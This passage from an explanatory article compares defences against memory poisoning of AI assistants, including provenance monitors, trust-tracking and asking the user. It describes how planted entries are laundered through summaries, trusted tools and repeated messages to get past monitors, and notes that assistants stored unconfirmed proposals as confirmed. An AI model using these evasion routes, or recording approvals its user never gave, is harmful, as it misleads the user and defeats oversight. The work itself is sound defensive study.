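| Maya's false address | 0.08 | passes |
| Maya's real address | 0.08 | passes |

Contact information cannot score above 0.1 on vulnerability, so the decision about Maya's address depends on $U$. If the model rates the address as moderately useful ($u=0.5$) and its reliability as low ($r=0$), $U$ is 0.30 and the policy rejects it. With the same usefulness rating and a medium reliability rating ($r=0.5$), $U$ is 0.50 and the policy saves it. Maya's real address would get the same ratings if it came in the same kind of email.

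The third level uses a seven-point checklist that covers the source, contradictions with other memories, whether anyone could verify the claim, and whether the entry could change the assistant's behaviour. An entry that scores badly on the behaviour item fails at once. A second model then looks for signs that the first model has been manipulated. A strict judge could reject entry 7 because an address can redirect private messages, but the same reason would justify rejecting every new address.

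The third level admitted an average of 15% of malicious memories with the GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models, compared with about 98% without a defence. With the small Llama model, it admitted 77%. When Torres and colleagues added the retrieval screen, the attacks changed the assistant's behaviour in fewer than 12% of trials with the three stronger models and 20% with Llama, compared with an average of about 60% across all four without a defence.

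PromptArmor, a detector that reads only the text, did much worse on the same politely worded attacks, catching 6% of them when running on the GPT model. This suggests that source information helps, but AM-Sentry's checklist also includes different questions about the text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source.

The stricter settings reduced performance in ordinary use only slightly. Torres and colleagues tested the assistants on the simulated working week, including events that changed earlier plans. With the A-Mem design, the match between answers and reference answers, scored from 0 to 1, typically fell by 0.01–0.04. The assistants chose the right tool about as often as before.

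These averages don't show how often AM-Sentry rejected a true new fact from an outside sender. This could happen often, because one of the retrieval screen's rules excludes unverifiable claims from untrusted external sources, and entry 6 fits that description as well as entry 7. Torres and colleagues also chose the weights by intuition and tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence.

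### Using an entry without letting it authorise an action

Louck's defence, TMA-NM, enforces the security rule from the model-checking study: no important action may depend on untrusted text that nobody has confirmed. A monitor outside the language model labels each entry at the time of saving, based on the channel it came through: the user, a trusted tool, the assistant itself or an untrusted outside source. When the assistant later proposes an action such as a payment or sending private data, the monitor follows four steps:

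1. It identifies the value that matters for security, such as the recipient's address.
2. If no untrusted entry supplied that value, it allows the action.
3. If an untrusted entry did supply it, the monitor looks for at least two independent trusted sources that support the same value. If it finds them, it allows the action.
4. Otherwise, it requires the user's approval for this particular action.

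If Dana asks the assistant to send Maya the photographs, the monitor traces the recipient's address to an untrusted email, finds no trusted source that supports it and prompts Dana to confirm it. It would do the same for Maya's real address if that had also come by email. After a false alarm, Dana therefore only has to answer one question, whereas the filters in earlier sections would have discarded the real address.

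Louck tested this in June 2026 on eight models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1. Some attacks used the planted text directly, while others first "laundered" it, for example by having the assistant summarise it, so that it no longer appeared to come from outside.

| Defence | Direct attacks | Laundered attacks | Supported legitimate actions allowed | Unsupported legitimate actions done without asking |
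|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Tracking derivation | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Laundered attacks succeeded as often with content scoring as with no defence. A language-model judge did better in a separate test on three models. At the strictest tested setting that allowed every legitimate action, it let through 26% of laundered attacks.

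The zeros for TMA-NM follow largely from the rules of the test. The attacker couldn't forge a source label, and the monitor blocks every unapproved action that depends on an untrusted value, so an attack could have succeeded only if the software had a fault. The tests are more informative about whether the assistant remains useful. When Louck ran the monitor on top of Mem0, attack success fell from 50% to 0%, and the assistant carried out 95 of 96 legitimate actions, the same number as without the monitor.

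Louck also reproduced four published attacks, including *Trojan Hippo*, which sends the user's data to an attacker. That attack succeeded 78% of the time both with no defence and with derivation tracking. Louck's version of derivation tracking looks for conflicts with values in a trusted registry, and the attacker's address didn't conflict with any of them. Maya's false address would get past such a check for the same reason. TMA-NM stopped the attack every time because it doesn't rely on finding a conflict.

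For unique facts, the last column of the table matters more than the 100% beside it. That 100% covers legitimate actions that at least two trusted sources already supported. When a legitimate action lacked this support, TMA-NM never carried it out without asking. Louck also varied the required number of supporting sources from one to four, but TMA-NM would still ask the user about an address with no support at every setting.

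TMA-NM also does little about false answers, which are enough for an attacker who wants Dana to go to the wrong street. If Dana asks, "What is Maya's email address?", the assistant may give the false one, ideally with a note on its source, and Dana may then copy it into a message. Louck found that planted entries still often biased answers under every defence.

The method also depends on correct labels. If Dana clicked one of the buttons that Microsoft found, a monitor that labels text by channel could record the prefilled request as Dana's own words. To avoid this, it would have to distinguish text that Dana typed from text that came from a link or a pasted email.

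### When one source looks like several

Two sources are better than one only if they are independent. Suppose $v$ means that an address is correct, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are two reports of it. Their combined weight as evidence is

$$\frac{P(e_1,e_2\mid v)}{P(e_1,e_2\mid\neg v)}=\frac{P(e_1\mid v)}{P(e_1\mid\neg v)}\times\frac{P(e_2\mid e_1,v)}{P(e_2\mid e_1,\neg v)}$$

If two independent reports give the same address, and each is 20 times as likely when the address is correct as when it is wrong, together they favour it by 400 to 1. If the second report is a copy of the first, it would appear whether or not the address was correct, so it adds no evidence and the combined ratio stays at 20 to 1.

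Louck describes three ways in which untrusted text can gain false support. Each could happen to Maya's false address:

- **Summaries.** The assistant writes a weekly summary that includes the address. The summary appears to be the assistant's own work, and the email is no longer visible.
- **Trusted tools.** The assistant copies the address into Dana's contacts. A later search of the contacts finds it there, apparently as separate evidence.
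- **Repetition.** The attacker sends a calendar invitation with the same address, so two messages now agree.

Rewriting can also make a claim sound more certain. Lin and colleagues describe a test called PASB, in which an assistant's stored notes sometimes stated claims more confidently than the user had. Editing those notes made the assistant rely on them less.

TMA-NM gives each summary the least trusted label among its sources. It labels a tool's output untrusted if any input was untrusted, and it doesn't count repeated untrusted messages as support.

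These rules could still fail in the contacts example. The input to a search for "Maya" months later is harmless, so the monitor might label the result as trusted. To prevent this, the monitor would have to require approval for saving a contact, or the contacts software would have to keep the original label.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, keep a record of which entries influenced each new one. Every entry has a signature and a trust level, from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). When the assistant writes a new entry, the system gives each entry that was in the prompt a weight between 0 and 1 for its influence on the new text. The new entry's level is then

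$$\text{trust}(c)=\max_p\;\mathbf{1}[w(p,c)>\tau]\;\text{trust}(p)$$

Here $c$ is the new entry, $p$ runs over the entries that were in the prompt, and $w(p,c)$ is the influence of $p$ on $c$. The term in bold is 1 if that influence exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The new entry therefore gets the trust level of the least trusted entry whose influence on it exceeds $\tau$.

Suppose the weekly summary draws on entry 3 (choir practice, level 0) and entry 7 (Maya's false address, level 3), and the threshold is 0.3. If entry 7 has an influence of 0.8, the summary is also at level 3. The assistant can still read it, but can't use it to justify a sensitive action. If the system estimates the influence of entry 7 at 0.2, it treats the summary as trusted.

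Repeated rewriting makes this mistake more likely. In one of Ouyang and Hou's scripted tests, influence started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each further rewrite. By the fifth rewrite it was about 0.22, so a system with a threshold of 0.3 would miss the connection and label the text as trusted. The system could avoid this by giving every entry in the prompt a weight of 1, but it would then distrust all of a summary that mentioned both choir and Maya, including the true and well-supported part about choir.

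In a scripted simulation, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of attack, while the full system stopped all three. Ouyang and Hou also ran six banking tasks with a real model in a deliberately vulnerable setup. The attack succeeded in all six tasks with no defence or with signatures alone, and in none with the full system. These tests are small, but they show that the tracking can work when the system records the connections correctly.

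Louck's tests of a similar design were less favourable. When the system couldn't tell where an entry came from and trusted it by default, attacks through summaries succeeded 78% of the time. Refusing such entries by default cut this to 0%, but it also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear. Attacks through trusted tools succeeded 74% of the time with either default.

Ouyang and Hou's system can also repair a suspicious action. If a payment's recipient comes from an untrusted entry and a trusted bill lists a different one, the system can use the recipient on the bill. It would have nothing to substitute for Maya's address, so it would have to refuse or ask Dana.

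A system can use metadata to detect some repeated entries without tracing their history. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das look for entries that share a writer, arrived in a burst or came from the same context, and use a language-model judge for borderline cases. Across 12 attacks, this combination raised the median detection rate from 30% to 100% and needed 68% fewer calls to the judge. It could flag five emails from one sender as a coordinated group even if their wording varied, but a single email about Maya would not form a group.

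### Evidence from outside the memory store

Dana's assistant may be able to search mail, contacts and calendars for support for a fact that appears only once in the memory store. But an attacker can write to some of these places too. Torres and colleagues delivered some of their attacks by calendar invitation, so a matching calendar entry can come from the same attacker as the email.

| Place | How a false address could get in | When it is good evidence |
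|---|---|---|
| Sent mail | Dana or the assistant replies to the attacker. | Dana wrote to Maya at that address before the suspicious email arrived. |
| Received mail | Anyone can send a message and sign it "Maya". | The message continues an older exchange with Maya's known account. |
| Contacts | Software adds senders automatically, or the assistant copies the address from memory. | Dana entered the address or checked it with Maya. |
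| Calendar | The attacker sends an invitation. | Dana created the event. |
| Public records | The attacker sets up a website or edits an open directory. | The organisation that keeps the record checks who is making changes. |

Dates can help rule out a source. If Dana was already writing to Maya at another address in January, that address can't have come from the March email that led to entry 7. The assistant should also separate messages Dana wrote from those it sent itself. If it had used entry 7 to send Maya a birthday greeting, the false address would appear in the sent mail.

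A search of Dana's old messages might find the same address for Maya, which would be good support for the entry. It might find a different one, which would expose a conflict that the memory store couldn't show. Or, if Dana and Maya always speak by phone, it would find no evidence for or against the entry.

Maya may have changed her address, so a conflict wouldn't prove that the new one is false. The assistant could message the old address to ask Maya to confirm the change before it sent any photographs. This would fail if Maya had lost access to the old account, but an attacker who controlled only the new address couldn't answer.

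The dental practice's official website or a professional register could confirm the move to Mill Lane, provided that the assistant found the site or register without following a link in the email. But public records are unlikely to contain Maya's private address.

Louck's rule requires two independent trusted sources, such as a company registry and a confirmation from a bank, but few personal facts have two. Even if Dana's contacts and sent mail agree, the contacts software may have copied the address from the mail, in which case they count as one source. Louck's tests use business tasks, so they don't show how often a search of someone's personal mail would find enough support.

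### Asking the user

Dana may know Maya's real address or be able to ask her for it, so confirmation could work when no other source gives it. The assistant could ask when it saves an entry or when it is about to use it. Lin and colleagues describe an example of each. In VerificAgent, people review memories before the system adds them to a fixed set. PerMIT asks the user to confirm an exact value for use with one particular tool.

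Asking the user to confirm entries when they are used, rather than when they are saved, usually requires fewer questions because many entries never affect an important action. Only two of Dana's eight entries came from emails. If the assistant asked about both when it saved them, Dana would have to check the dentist's street months before needing it. If it waited until an action depended on one of them, the first question might be about the photographs.

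A simple rule for when to ask is

$$p\,d\,H>c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the entry is false, $d$ is the chance that Dana would notice, $H$ is the harm of acting on a false entry and $c$ is the harm of interrupting her. Suppose, as estimated earlier, that 1 in 50 entries from emails is planted, and that Dana would notice half of the false ones. If sending the photographs to a stranger is 1,000 times as bad as an interruption, asking prevents 10 times as much harm as it causes. If going to the wrong street is 50 times as bad, asking prevents only half as much harm as it causes, and the assistant should just mention that the address came from an email.

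The result depends heavily on $d$. If Dana approved almost everything out of habit and noticed only 1 false entry in 20, asking about the photographs would only just break even. Frequent questions could lower $d$ further, because people may stop reading them.

None of these studies measured how often people notice a false memory. Louck assumes that the attacker doesn't control the user's approval, but an attacker may not need to if Dana approves a false address by mistake. Ouyang and Hou's system can ask the user, but in their main tests they set it to refuse suspicious actions outright. In the donated ChatGPT data, the assistant had saved nearly all the entries without being asked, so users may not know what is in their stores.

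The wording of the question probably matters. "Send the photographs to Maya?" leaves out the address, which is the uncertain part. It would be better for the assistant to show the address and say that it came from an unfamiliar sender in March and that Dana has never written to it. The assistant could also ask, "Which address should I use for Maya?" Dana couldn't answer that with a habitual yes, but the check would fail if Dana copied the address from the suspicious email.

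An approval should also apply only to what the user saw. In TMA-NM, an approval covers one tool, one exact value and one use, so an attacker can't get approval for one recipient and then substitute another. Software should record the approval directly from the user's response, because a language model may record one that Dana never gave, much as Hermes and OpenJarvis stored unacknowledged proposals as confirmed.
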